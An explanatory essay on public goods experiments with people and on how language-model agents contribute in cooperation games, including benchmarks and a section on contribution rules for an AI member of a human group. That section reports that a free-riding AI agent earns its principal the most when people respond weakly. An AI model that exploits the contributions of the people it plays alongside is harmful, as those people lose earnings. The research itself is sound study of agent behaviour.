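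A consistent contributor never earns more than the other members of the same group but, if the marginal return is high enough, may earn more than in a group whose contributions decline. In the hand model with a return of 0.4, an unconditional contributor among three conditional cooperators earns about 213 tokens over ten rounds, compared with 227 for behaving like the other three. With a return of two thirds, as in these experiments, the figures are 356 and 274. The two strategies break even at a return of about 0.44, or about 0.62 if people respond with a slope of only 0.5. Weber and Murnighan found that their first confederates earned slightly more than members of the control groups, but the difference could have been due to chance.

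The return also affects how people respond. In the month-long game, some groups had a return of 0.75 and others 0.30. Having a consistent contributor in the group was associated with larger contributions from the other members at the higher return, but with no difference at the lower one. The slope in the model therefore depends on the payoffs, as does a person's type.

### One selfish member

In *One bad apple?* (2015), de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel identified each participant's type before assigning them to a uniform or mixed group. Because the experimenters chose the groups, selfish members could not have joined in response to a group's behaviour. Groups with more selfish members were less efficient, as the model predicts.

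The hand model assumes that people respond only to the average contribution, so a conditional cooperator should give the same amount whether the other three members give 15, 15 and 0 or 10 each. *The Bad Apple Effect and Social Value Orientation in Public-Goods Dilemmas* reports a test of something close to this assumption, in which experimenters varied what 96 participants learned about an uncooperative member's contributions while holding the group's total constant. Cooperation fell among both selfishly and cooperatively inclined participants when the uncooperative member was visible. If people respond this way, the model understates the damage such a member does whenever members can see one another's individual contributions.

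Suspicion of a newcomer can be enough to reduce cooperation. In *Group (Re-)formation in Public Good Games*, Grund, Harbring and Thommes (2016) rearranged groups between two stretches of play. Previous group membership made no difference, except when exactly one stranger joined three people who already knew one another's play. Those groups cooperated significantly less than all the others. The old members seem to have assumed the newcomer was uncooperative, and they also cooperated less readily among themselves. In further sessions, giving the members certain information prevented this mistake. In the hand model, such suspicion corresponds to a lower starting point, and a group of conditional cooperators never recovers from a low start by itself.

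### Groups of similar people

If free riders cause conditional cooperators to contribute less, separating the two should help sustain contributions. In *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, Gächter and Thöni (2005) had students play a single round in groups of three, with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.6, without knowing what would follow. The experimenters then ranked everyone by contribution, grouped them in threes from the top down, and told them how the groups had been formed. Each new group then played ten rounds. The table compares these groups with randomly formed groups, which the experimenters afterwards divided into thirds by contribution.

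| | Single round before sorting | Ten rounds, sorted groups | Ten rounds, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 18.1 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 10.1 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| All groups | – | 13.9 | 9.5 |

The comparison for the top third is demanding because the random groups in that row are the ones that turned out best. The top sorted groups still gave 4.3 tokens more. Their median contribution in the last round was 20, and they did about as well as the best random groups in separate sessions where members could punish one another.

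Members of the middle groups had given about 10 tokens in the single round. A model with a slope below 1 predicts that their contributions would decline from there, but they rose to an average of 15. Gächter and Thöni speculate that many people are willing to cooperate but hold back for fear of free riders, and give more once they learn that the sorting has removed them. Someone who measured only their first contributions would have mistaken them for weak cooperators.

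The random groups also departed from the model, since their average contribution stayed fairly level until the eighth round and then dropped. These groups kept the same members throughout, while the Zurich groups changed every round. When the members stay the same, someone who contributes in one round can hope the others will respond in the next, until there are no rounds left. Contributions are therefore more likely to decline steadily when members keep changing, and to drop sharply near the end when the same people play for a known number of rounds.

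In this experiment the members knew they were among similar people, so the results reflect both sorting and knowing about it. Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe (2007), in *Disposition, history and contributions in public goods experiments*, compared random groups with groups formed according to members' contributions. They traced the usual decline in contributions under random grouping to initially cooperative people who kept meeting free riders. Keeping such people together significantly increased their contributions. Gächter and Thöni read this work as a sign that sorting can raise cooperation even among people who don't know about it.

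Sorting does not always work. In an earlier study that Gächter and Thöni discuss, Ockenfels and Weimann sorted people by their contributions over ten rounds of a repeated game and found no effect. Contributions in a repeated game are a poor signal of who is cooperative, because a selfish person also has reasons to contribute until near the end. A group that wants to select cooperators should therefore look at what people do when their choices have no later consequences.

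Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2018) surveyed 62 papers and found that cooperators are highly sensitive to free riders however the groups form. In their meta-analysis, average cooperation did not differ between groups that members chose and groups that experimenters assigned. Choosing their own groups also did not make cooperators more likely to end up with similar partners. Free riders want to join cooperators too, which makes it harder for cooperators to group together.

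One way around this is to make the cooperative group unattractive to selfish people. *Sustaining cooperation through self-sorting* describes four experiments in which people could join groups that had committed themselves to charity, and these groups sustained contributions to their own shared pot. The people who preferred these groups had schedules no steeper than anyone else's, but they gave more on average across the schedule. As the fixed amount in the hand model would suggest, a group can keep contributions steady because its members give more at every level, even though they don't match others' contributions more closely.

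### When a minority decides the outcome

*When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* (Camerer and Fehr, 2006) argues that whether a few people can determine what a whole group does depends on the incentives they create for everyone else. A selfish minority can produce an uncooperative outcome if its behaviour gives people who care about others a reason to imitate it. A minority who care about others can produce a cooperative outcome if their behaviour gives selfish people a reason to cooperate.

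The ordinary public goods game with changing groups favours the selfish minority. Conditional cooperators have a reason to cut back when they meet free riders. Free riders earn the most by keeping everything, whatever others contribute, so meeting conditional cooperators gives them no reason to contribute.

Letting one person move first can reverse this. In the two-member game with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.75, a selfish first mover who keeps everything earns 20, since neither a selfish partner nor a conditional cooperator will then contribute. One who contributes everything earns 30 if the partner is a conditional cooperator and 15 if the partner is selfish. Contributing therefore has the higher expected payoff when more than a third of possible partners are conditional cooperators. Selfish first movers who know the odds should contribute if the share is 40% but not if it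 is 30%, so a change of a few percentage points near the threshold can switch the behaviour of all of them.

Repetition with the same partners can have a similar effect, and the lowest-ranked groups in Gächter and Thöni's experiment may be an example. Their members had contributed 0.8 tokens on average in the single round, which makes most of them look like free riders. Yet they gave about 8 tokens on average over the ten rounds, apparently more than the worst random groups, although their cooperation collapsed in the last round. One explanation is that each member suspected that some of the others were conditional cooperators with low expectations, and thought it worth encouraging them until the ninth round. Another is that they saw they had nobody to exploit and realised that they could earn money only by cooperating.

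Having a leader who contributes first doesn't raise contributions in every game. Gächter discusses the economist Hal Varian's 1994 theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, a group contributes less when its members move in turn than when they move at the same time. The first mover can give nothing and rely on the others to provide the good, but only if they want it enough to make up the shortfall. For example, one flatmate may never buy washing-up liquid because another can't stand to be without it. Conditional cooperators instead give less when the leader gives less. A selfish leader could therefore lose by giving nothing to a group of conditional cooperators, but could gain by it if the followers would provide the good alone. In Weber and Murnighan's experiments, all the members chose at the same time and could respond only in later rounds, so the confederates were not leaders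 in this sense.

### Forests in Ethiopia

Laboratory groups last an hour or two and share small sums. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, 2010) tested whether the types also matter where people depend on a common resource. The study covered 49 groups in the Bale region that jointly manage their forests. The researchers measured conditional cooperation with an experiment, surveyed members about their effort in monitoring the forest, and compared both with the forest's condition.

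Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully. Part of the reason was that, besides adjusting their own use of the forest, conditional cooperators enforced cooperation by spending time and effort on monitoring. None of the models above includes monitoring, and it may explain how real groups avoid the decline that is almost inevitable in the models.

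The researchers did not assign people to groups, so the direction of cause is less certain than in the laboratory. Living beside a well-managed forest might make people more willing to cooperate. A later study, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, uses methods meant to account for existing differences between groups and for how they formed. It found that groups with both formal rules on use and cooperative values, not just one of the two, had the best forests.

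## Testing how a language-model agent contributes

A language model can fill in a contribution schedule in seconds and play the same game hundreds of times, so an LLM agent is in some ways easier to test than a person. But its behaviour in one test often doesn't predict its behaviour in the next.

Many evaluations rely on self-play, in which copies of the same model fill every place in the group. Suppose four copies each contribute 10 of their 20 tokens every round. The model could be a conditional cooperator that exactly matches the average contribution of the others, or it could have a fixed habit of contributing half. Both would produce the same record because no copy ever departs from the pattern. If a program that contributes nothing replaces one copy, each remaining copy sees the others contribute an average of 6.7 tokens. Conditional cooperators then drop to 6.7 and, in the next round,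 to 4.4, while agents with a fixed habit stay at 10.

A tester therefore has to change something and watch whether contributions change with it. The tests below start with the cheapest.

| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot choice | Nothing | What the agent contributes with no history to respond to |
| Contribution schedule | The stated average of the others | Whether stated contributions rise with it |
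| Scripted partners | The fixed rule the other members follow | Whether the agent responds to others during play |
| Horizon or stake | The number of rounds, the risk or the marginal return | Whether contributions follow incentives |
| Stated goal | Whose earnings the agent should care about | How much of the behaviour is a default |
| Other models | Who fills the other places | Whether the agent's habits work alongside different ones |

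### One-shot choices, with and without reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a single choice between keeping its endowment and putting all of it in a pot that was doubled and split equally among four group members. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When they made the model work through five or six written steps first (chain of thought), contributions fell by about 60%. With 15 steps, it contributed in a third of the trials. Asking it to reconsider its first decision had a similar effect.

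GPT-4o wrote these steps itself. In the example Li and Shirado report, the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, so the procedure may have added a selfish goal as well as extra thinking.

They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The table gives the number of contributions in 100 trials.

| Developer | Without reasoning | | With reasoning | |
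|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23 | R1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same, with extended thinking | 93 |

Most of these pairs differ in more than reasoning, because the developers trained the two models differently. Claude is the only case where the same model was tested with reasoning off and on, and its contributions barely changed.

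Later work also weakens the idea that reasoning itself makes models selfish. In 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models free-ride more in public goods games. But *CoopEval* (2026) reports that recent models told to maximise their own points defect in one-shot games with or without reasoning, so the 2025 gap may have come partly from what each model did when the prompt left the goal open. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) contradicts the 2025 finding. It tested 41 open-weight models (models anyone can download) in six group games and scored play from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the selfish equilibrium. Reasoning variants scored 0.02 higher on average, with a margin of error of about 0.09, and asking for a chain of thought made no detectable difference.

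One-off choices can also make an agent look more generous than it is in games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three open-weight models 15 tests of one-off choices, such as dividing money. The models then played three kinds of two-player dilemma with a scripted partner whose rule was given in the prompt. All three models gave the other person's payoff about as much weight as their own in the one-off tests, but almost none in the games. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, so a game with different payoffs is a better guide to an agent's contributions than questions about dividing money.

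### Contribution schedules and the missing decline

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran both a schedule test and the ordinary ten-round game on Qwen 2.5, an older open-weight model family from Alibaba. The models came in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo kept the usual group size and payoffs for the game and compared the models with 96 people in St. Gallen.

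For the schedules, Teo told a model that each of the other three players would contribute a certain amount, from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of 2, and repeated each question 20 times. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens, depending on the randomness setting. The 7-billion-parameter model added 0.25 to 0.34, and the 32-billion-parameter model added 0.47 to 0.70. By this measure, the largest model is about as responsive as a human conditional cooperator.

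Over ten rounds, the people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose slightly at every model size, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Teo tried 360 combinations of model size, randomness, numerical precision, training and wording, and none produced a decline as steep as the human one. Training a model to follow instructions raised its opening contribution, and affected it more than any other factor did.

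Teo concludes that the models choose a contribution based on the kind of game they recognise and keep to it, without revising what they expect of others. The flat contributions alone don't prove this, because each group contained only copies of one model. Conditional cooperators grouped together can also contribute steadily if each gives enough when the others give nothing. For example, an agent that gives 4 tokens when the others give nothing, and adds 0.55 for each token of the others' average, would settle at about 8.9 in a group of its own copies. That is close to the 32-billion-parameter model's contribution of about 8 in the last round.

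Contributions by LLM agents do decline in some experiments. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large play a game that was known to end after ten rounds. About 40% to 60% of the agents contributed in the early rounds, and far fewer did by the end. The decline was steeper with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones.

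Even if cooperation among agents declines as it does among people, the agents may be following different rules. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. They first tried nine open-weight models on a grid of 625 players, then kept Llama 4 because its overall level of cooperation was closest to the human level.

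Cooperation among the Llama agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. On the grid, average cooperation matched only roughly, with people cooperating in 37% of rounds and the agents in 29%. Individual cooperation rates matched much less well, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among the agents. On a second network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, simulated players who all cooperated at random with the same probability came closer to the human spread than the Llama agents did.

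People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just done so, but on the grid, Llama agents that had just defected were less likely to cooperate when more neighbours had cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some of the figures closer to the human ones, but didn't remove this difference. So even if agents cooperate as much as people overall, that is weak evidence about how they would respond to a free rider or a generous newcomer.

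### A benchmark for judging contributions

The most thorough tests use the collective-risk game. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games with one model from each of five developers: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds, seeing everyone's contributions after every round. The group's target is 120 units, which is 20 per player, or 2 a round, if split equally. The prompt includes the risk that players will lose everything they kept if the group falls short.

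To judge the models' choices, Huynh and colleagues worked out which contributions would earn the most. If all six players contribute 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each finishes with an average of 36 at a 10% risk, but only 4 at a 90% risk. The two plans earn the same on average at a 50% risk. Below that, the group earns most by contributing nothing, and above it by reaching exactly 120.

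They then proved which outcomes are stable, meaning that no player could earn more by changing only their own contribution. (Game theorists call these Nash equilibria.) The proof covers three cases, for any risk below 100%:

- **The pot ends above 120.** Someone could have given 2 less and the group would still have reached the target, so this is never stable.
- **The pot ends below 120.** Anyone who contributed would have earned more by keeping the money, so this is stable only if nobody contributed. One player can add at most 40 and cannot rescue the group alone.
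- **The pot ends at exactly 120.** A player's best alternative is to contribute nothing and accept the risk. The outcome is stable if nobody has contributed more than 40 times the risk.

At a 30% risk, the limit in the last case is 12 units. Six players giving 12 each reach only 72, so no stable outcome meets the target. At a 90% risk, the limit is 36, well above an equal share, so meeting the target can be stable. Everyone contributing nothing is also stable, so the benchmark doesn't predict which of the two outcomes a group will reach.

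The benchmark assumes that players care about average earnings, but a cautious player might reasonably contribute even when the risk is low. The clearest sign of a fixed habit is contributing when it lowers the player's own earnings and helps nobody, whatever the player's attitude to risk. This happens when the risk is zero, or when the outcome is already settled because the pot has reached 120 or can no longer reach it.

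### Scripted partners

In 1,000 of the games, one model played with five programs that followed a fixed rule, and the model was not told that they were programs. If the partners always give 0, the group cannot reach the target, and if they always give 4, it reaches the target without the model's help, so the model's best response in both cases is to contribute nothing. If they always give 2, its best response is to contribute nothing when the risk is below 50% and 20 units when it is above.

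The models played exactly optimally in 186 games, and in all of those the best response was an equal share, which was also their usual contribution. An agent that doesn't know its partners are scripted may have good reason to contribute early while it learns what they do, so contributions after the outcome is settled are clearer evidence of waste. Partners who always give 4 fill the pot by the end of round six at the latest. After that, Grok contributed another 16 units per game and Qwen another 8, while the other three models contributed about 1 or less. The prompt didn't display the running total, so some of the waste may come from errors in addition.

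The models responded to their partners. When partners always gave one of three fixed amounts, that amount explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, while the risk explained at most 5%. But not every model responded like a conditional cooperator. Qwen contributed less when its partners gave more, with about 30 units beside partners who gave nothing and 20 beside partners who always gave 4.

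A fourth script was meant to copy the group's average, but in practice it was another fixed rule. Each copier averaged the model's contribution of 0, 2 or 4 with the four partners' contributions of 2, then rounded to the nearest allowed amount, which was always 2. Testing whether an agent will contribute to encourage others requires partners who can give more when the agent does, which means using smaller steps between allowed amounts or fewer partners.

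### Changing the stake, the horizon and the history

The next table gives results from self-play at 11 risk levels from 0 to 100%, with ten games per model at each level. Earnings are averages over all risk levels.

| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Groups reaching the target | Earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
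| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Best possible | 0 | – | 25.5 |

Every model except Grok contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. By contrast, in the original experiment, half of the human groups reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at 10%. Four of the five models contributed even at zero risk. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed nothing at zero risk but gave its usual share at 10%, so it responded to whether there was a risk but not to how large the risk was.

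Much of this doesn't show up in success rates. Gemini and Grok groups both reached the target every time, but Grok players kept a quarter as much as Gemini players because they continued contributing after the target had been met. In the Qwen groups that failed, players gave 2 in each of the first nine rounds, then almost all gave nothing in the tenth. Every one of these groups would have reached the target if its players had repeated their previous move.

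Stakes do change contributions in other games. In the three-player experiment by Huynh and colleagues, cooperation rose with the multiplier applied to the pot, as it usually does among people.

Changing the game's horizon is informative because a known last round removes any reason to contribute for the sake of later ones. Teo found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of leading to another than when the game had a fixed end. The smaller models did not distinguish between the two conditions. But when the prompt announced the final round, the 32-billion model still gave its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. Qwen3-235B, a later model from the same developer, did stop contributing in the last round of the collective-risk game. *SODE* (2026) reports that reasoning models tend to optimise over short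 horizons, and that describing the interaction as long-term can lead them to reciprocate again.

The amount of history in the prompt can matter as much as the number of rounds left. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds agents saw in four social dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80. In another, Llama 4 Scout cooperated under 1% of the time with two past rounds, 99% with three and 0% with five. These figures are for agents answering without written reasoning, and some varied widely between runs. An agent that passes a test with a short history therefore needs a second test with as much history as it will see in use.

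### Wording and stated goals

In the ordinary prompt for the collective-risk game, Huynh and colleagues called the pot a "climate account" and told players that the group must reach its target, but did not tell them what to want. In one version, they removed the moral and descriptive wording. In another, they also told each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions out of 40.

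| Model | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

At zero risk, removing the moral wording changed little, but stating a selfish goal almost ended contributions by Claude and Gemini. Much of their apparent generosity was default behaviour when the prompt stated no goal. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Claude and Gemini still contributed a full share at 10% risk, which only a strongly risk-averse player would do. These results come from a single phrasing of the goal. No version told the players to maximise the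 group's earnings, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from having any goal rather than a selfish one.

Small changes in wording had large effects on some models. The prompt included two reminders that the target worked out at 2 per player per round. Removing them raised Qwen's average contribution at risks of 10% and 90% from 18 to 35. One rewording that left the rules unchanged lowered Grok's from 35 to 21. A tester should try several wordings before attributing a contribution to the model.

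Misunderstanding the game does not fully explain the models' failure to adjust to the risk. In separate questions, Huynh and colleagues asked whether contributing 2 every round and reaching the target pays more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but they hardly changed their contributions.

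*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) found the same gap between understanding and choice in larger models. Its agents had a private objective and chose between a query that benefited the group and a local action. When the query would lower their own payoff, models named Fable and Opus chose it in 98% and 46% of decisions, although both always identified the option with the higher payoff for themselves. Asking an agent which option has the higher payoff therefore tests its comprehension but poorly predicts its choice.

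A goal can also be given as a character description. When Huynh and colleagues described the three players as selfish, contributions fell to between 0 and 2% for all three models. When they described the players as cooperative, contributions differed more between models and, for GPT-4o, between languages. Abels and colleagues gave agents 24 profiles that put different weights on their own money, other people's money, equality and the environment. The weights they inferred from play broadly matched the instructions, but more closely in some games than in others. Agents told to care only about the environment would have put a weight of 1 on it if they had followed the instruction fully. Their estimated weight was 0.99 in a collective-risk game but 0.42 in a game where they drew on a shared resource. An operator who relies on such an instruction should therefore test whether agents follow it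 in a game that resembles the real task.

### Other models in the group

In the last set of games, Huynh and colleagues formed six-player groups from two models, testing every pair of models and every way of dividing the six places between them. Groups of only Gemini players had always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Players otherwise gave exactly 2 a round, so one missing contribution in the last round left the pot at 118, short of the target. If every Qwen player had given 2 instead of 0 in that round, with all other moves unchanged, 92% of the 323 failed mixed groups containing Qwen would have succeeded.

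Groups of Claude or Grok players coped better with a Qwen player because they contributed more than the minimum. One Grok player among five Qwen players saved most games, at considerable cost to itself. Most of the other models contributed less as the number of Grok players increased. With five Grok players in the group, GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 10 units, half its usual share.

A model that contributes generously can also contribute less when grouped with a different model. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began by contributing about 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. Their rates converged below 50%, as o1 contributed more and GPT-4o much less. GPT-4o would have looked like an unconditional contributor if tested only with copies of itself. Within mixed groups, o1 earned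 more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. After ten rounds, players averaged 3,932 points in all-GPT-4o groups and 740 in all-o1 groups.

These differences matter if operators keep the agents that earn most. In any one collective-risk game with a risk below 100%, a player who contributes less than another has higher expected earnings, because both face the same pot and the same chance of loss. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population in which agents tend to switch to the model of a higher-earning agent. With six agents, all playing in one group, Qwen came to dominate. At a 90% risk, the resulting groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if all five models had been equally common.

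With 30 agents playing in randomly formed groups, Gemini dominated at risks of 50% and 90%. Qwen agents still earned more than others in their group, but they were often grouped with one another and failed together, while Gemini agents did well when grouped with one another. The shift to Gemini appeared with as few as seven or eight agents. At a 10% risk, Qwen won in both population sizes. The results held with stronger selection and larger populations, but not when selection was weak or one of the candidate models was missing. An operator who compares agents only with others in the same group will tend to select the one that contributes least.

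### Adding a punishment stage

Teo also tested whether the option to punish raises contributions, as it does among people. After each round, an agent could assign up to 10 points to each of the others. Each point cost the agent 1 token and took 3 from the target. In the human data, final-round contributions were about 3 tokens without punishment and 15 with it. For the Qwen 2.5 models, punishment lowered final-round contributions at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

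One possible reason is that many agents punished the wrong members. In the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, members who contributed more received more punishment. Only the 32-billion model tended to punish low contributors. Revenge, which sometimes leads human free riders to punish cooperators, does not seem to explain this. Agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish in the next round, and the 1.5- and 14-billion models already showed the pattern in round one, before anyone had been punished. Whether the points were called deductions, fees or simply points made no consistent difference.

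The targeting results vary across sizes and wordings, and Teo treats them as needing replication. The software counted any reply it couldn't parse as no punishment, so the agents may have punished more than the data suggest. The failure to raise contributions is more consistent, but the evidence comes from one family of small, older models.

### How far the results apply to current models

None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. Li and Shirado tested models that are several generations old. Huynh and colleagues used newer ones, but chose the kind that an operator would plausibly run in large numbers, and their Qwen and Grok versions had no reasoning mode. Their results are therefore more relevant to many cheap assistants than to a single advanced agent. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* covers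 the models closest to the current leaders, and the strongest of these still differed greatly in how often they gave up their own payoff for the group.

Some evidence suggests that these games predict behaviour in more realistic work. Kumar and colleagues had the same open-weight models work in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports under a shared budget. Models that had put more effort into a coordination game produced more accurate reports, even after controlling for general ability. The games also ran a median of 67 times faster than the team tasks. However, this result comes from a coordination game, in which everyone gains if all make an effort, so it is weaker evidence that public goods games can predict which models will overuse a shared budget.

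## Choosing a contribution rule for an AI member among people

Most of the evidence on contribution rules for an AI member concerns three simple ones: always contribute the full endowment, copy what the others gave in the last round, or never contribute. The best choice depends on whether the agent's operator cares about the whole group's earnings or only the principal's, and on how strongly people respond to the agent's contributions. In the one experiment that compared all three rules, people responded weakly.

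### Earnings under each rule

The hand model with a slope of 0.8 can be extended to a group of three people and an AI member. A copying agent starts with 10 tokens, as the people do, then gives exactly the average of what the people gave in the previous round.

In round two, the people give 8 tokens each and the agent gives 10. Each person sees the other three members give an average of 8.7 and gives 80% of that, or 6.9, in round three. From then on, people's contributions fall by about 15% a round, compared with 20% when all four members are people. The decline is slower because the agent matches people's contributions in full, but it continues because the agent never gives more than people have just given.

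The table uses the usual marginal return of 0.4.

| Agent's rule | Each person gives in round 10 | Principal earns in 10 rounds | Each person earns in 10 rounds | Principal earns in 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always contribute 20 | 11.4 | 213 | 302 | 648 |
| Copy, starting with 10 | 2.2 | 226 | 234 | 632 |
| Copy, starting with 20 | 2.7 | 227 | 244 | 634 |
| Never contribute | 0.03 | 226 | 204 | 626 |

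Over ten rounds, an agent that never contributes earns its principal slightly more than one that always contributes, entirely because of the first four rounds, when people are still giving. In round one, the free rider earns 32 tokens, compared with 20 for the constant contributor. From round five, the constant contributor earns more in every round, but by less than 2 tokens, so its total doesn't overtake the free rider's until round 18.

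Over ten rounds, the copying agent earns about as much as the free-riding one, and each person earns 30 tokens more than with the free rider. So in this model, even an operator who cares only about the principal gains nothing from free riding. If the agent contributes 20 tokens in the first round and copies after that, the principal earns the same overall and each person earns another 10 tokens.

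These results assume that people respond to an AI member as they would to a person, and that they respond strongly. The constant contributor can catch up only if it eventually earns more than the 20 tokens a round that a free rider gets from keeping its endowment. At a return of 0.4, that requires each person to give more than 10 tokens, which happens only if the slope is above 0.75. At a slope of 0.5, the constant contributor ends up earning 14 a round, so it falls further behind the longer the game lasts. The results also change if people keep giving a fixed amount whatever others do, because a free-riding agent could then benefit from their contributions indefinitely.

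### An experiment with all three rules

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* reports the closest test of these predictions, with a final sample of 236 people. In each group, three people played ten rounds with a bot that followed one of three rules: contribute its full 100 tokens, match the average contribution from the previous round, or give nothing. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5, so each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to each player. They told some groups that the fourth player was a human and others that it was an AI, but told no one the bot's rule. After each round, people saw the group's total contribution but not who had given what.

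In every condition, contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and declined to about 30 to 40. The experimenters had predicted that people would contribute less alongside an AI, more alongside a generous bot and less alongside a free-riding one, but none of these effects clearly appeared. The hand model, scaled up to 100 tokens, predicts that people would give 56 on average with the generous bot and 11 with the free-riding one.

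The evidence on the label is stronger than the evidence on the rule. A statistically nonsignificant result may only mean that the sample was too small to detect a difference, so the experimenters also ran an equivalence test on the label. They chose 5 tokens as the smallest difference that would matter and tested whether the data ruled out a larger one in either direction. People gave an estimated 0.4 tokens less with the AI label, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. The whole interval is within 5 tokens of zero, so the two labels count as equivalent by this standard.

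The experimenters did not preregister this test. Five tokens is about an eighth of what people typically gave. Their regression accounts for differences between participants but not between groups, even though the three people in a group respond to one another. With only about 80 groups, the interval probably understates the uncertainty.

The study included no equivalence test for the bot's rule and had only about 13 groups for each combination of rule and label. The regression's estimates for the rules also hold the previous round's contributions constant, so they leave out any influence the bot had by raising or lowering the contributions people saw, which is its only influence in the hand model.

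A better guide to the rule's effect is how people responded to the previous round. Leaving out the small terms for label, rule and round, the estimated equation is:

contribution = 25 + 0.14 × others' last contribution + 0.28 × own last contribution

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* doesn't specify whether the others' contribution is an average or a total, but only an average fits the data. If people give 41 tokens and the bot gives 50 on average across the three rules, the others' average is 44 and the equation gives a contribution of about 43. With their total of 132, the equation gives about 55, far above what people contributed.

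Switching the bot from never to always contributing raises the average contribution of each person's groupmates by 33 tokens. People would then give about 5 tokens more in the next round. The effect grows to about 7 tokens as people repeat part of their own last contribution and respond to one another. An experiment of this size could easily miss an effect of 7 tokens in 100.

The experimenters suggest that showing only totals diluted the bot's behaviour, since it was one of four contributors and nobody could tell which. This can't be the whole explanation, because people in the hand model also respond only to an average, yet the bot's rule makes a difference of about 45 tokens there. Most of the gap comes from how weakly people responded in this experiment. They gave 0.14 tokens more for each extra token in the others' last average. In the Zurich experiment by Fischbacher and Gächter, the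 two estimated equations together imply an increase of about 0.32 tokens, more than twice as much.

When people respond weakly, a different rule earns the most. The next table shows where contributions and earnings would settle if people followed the equation above in every round.

| Agent's rule | Each person gives | Principal earns per round | Each person earns per round | Group earns per round |
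|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always contribute 100 | 47 | 91 | 143 | 521 |
| Copy | 43 | 122 | 122 | 486 |
| Never contribute | 40 | 145 | 105 | 460 |

Free riding now earns the principal the most however long the game lasts, because people keep giving 40 tokens whatever the agent does. The group still earns 61 more tokens a round with a generous agent than with a free-riding one, but 50 of these come from the agent's own contribution and only 11 from people giving more. An operator should therefore expect a generous agent to help mainly through what it contributes, and only a little by encouraging others to give.

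### When people know which partner is the machine

Whether a partner is labelled as a human or an AI matters more in games where people can direct their behaviour at a particular partner. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had 403 Americans play a trust game. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player gets nothing. Of the second players trusted by a person, 75% chose the equal split, compared with 34% of those trusted by an AI.

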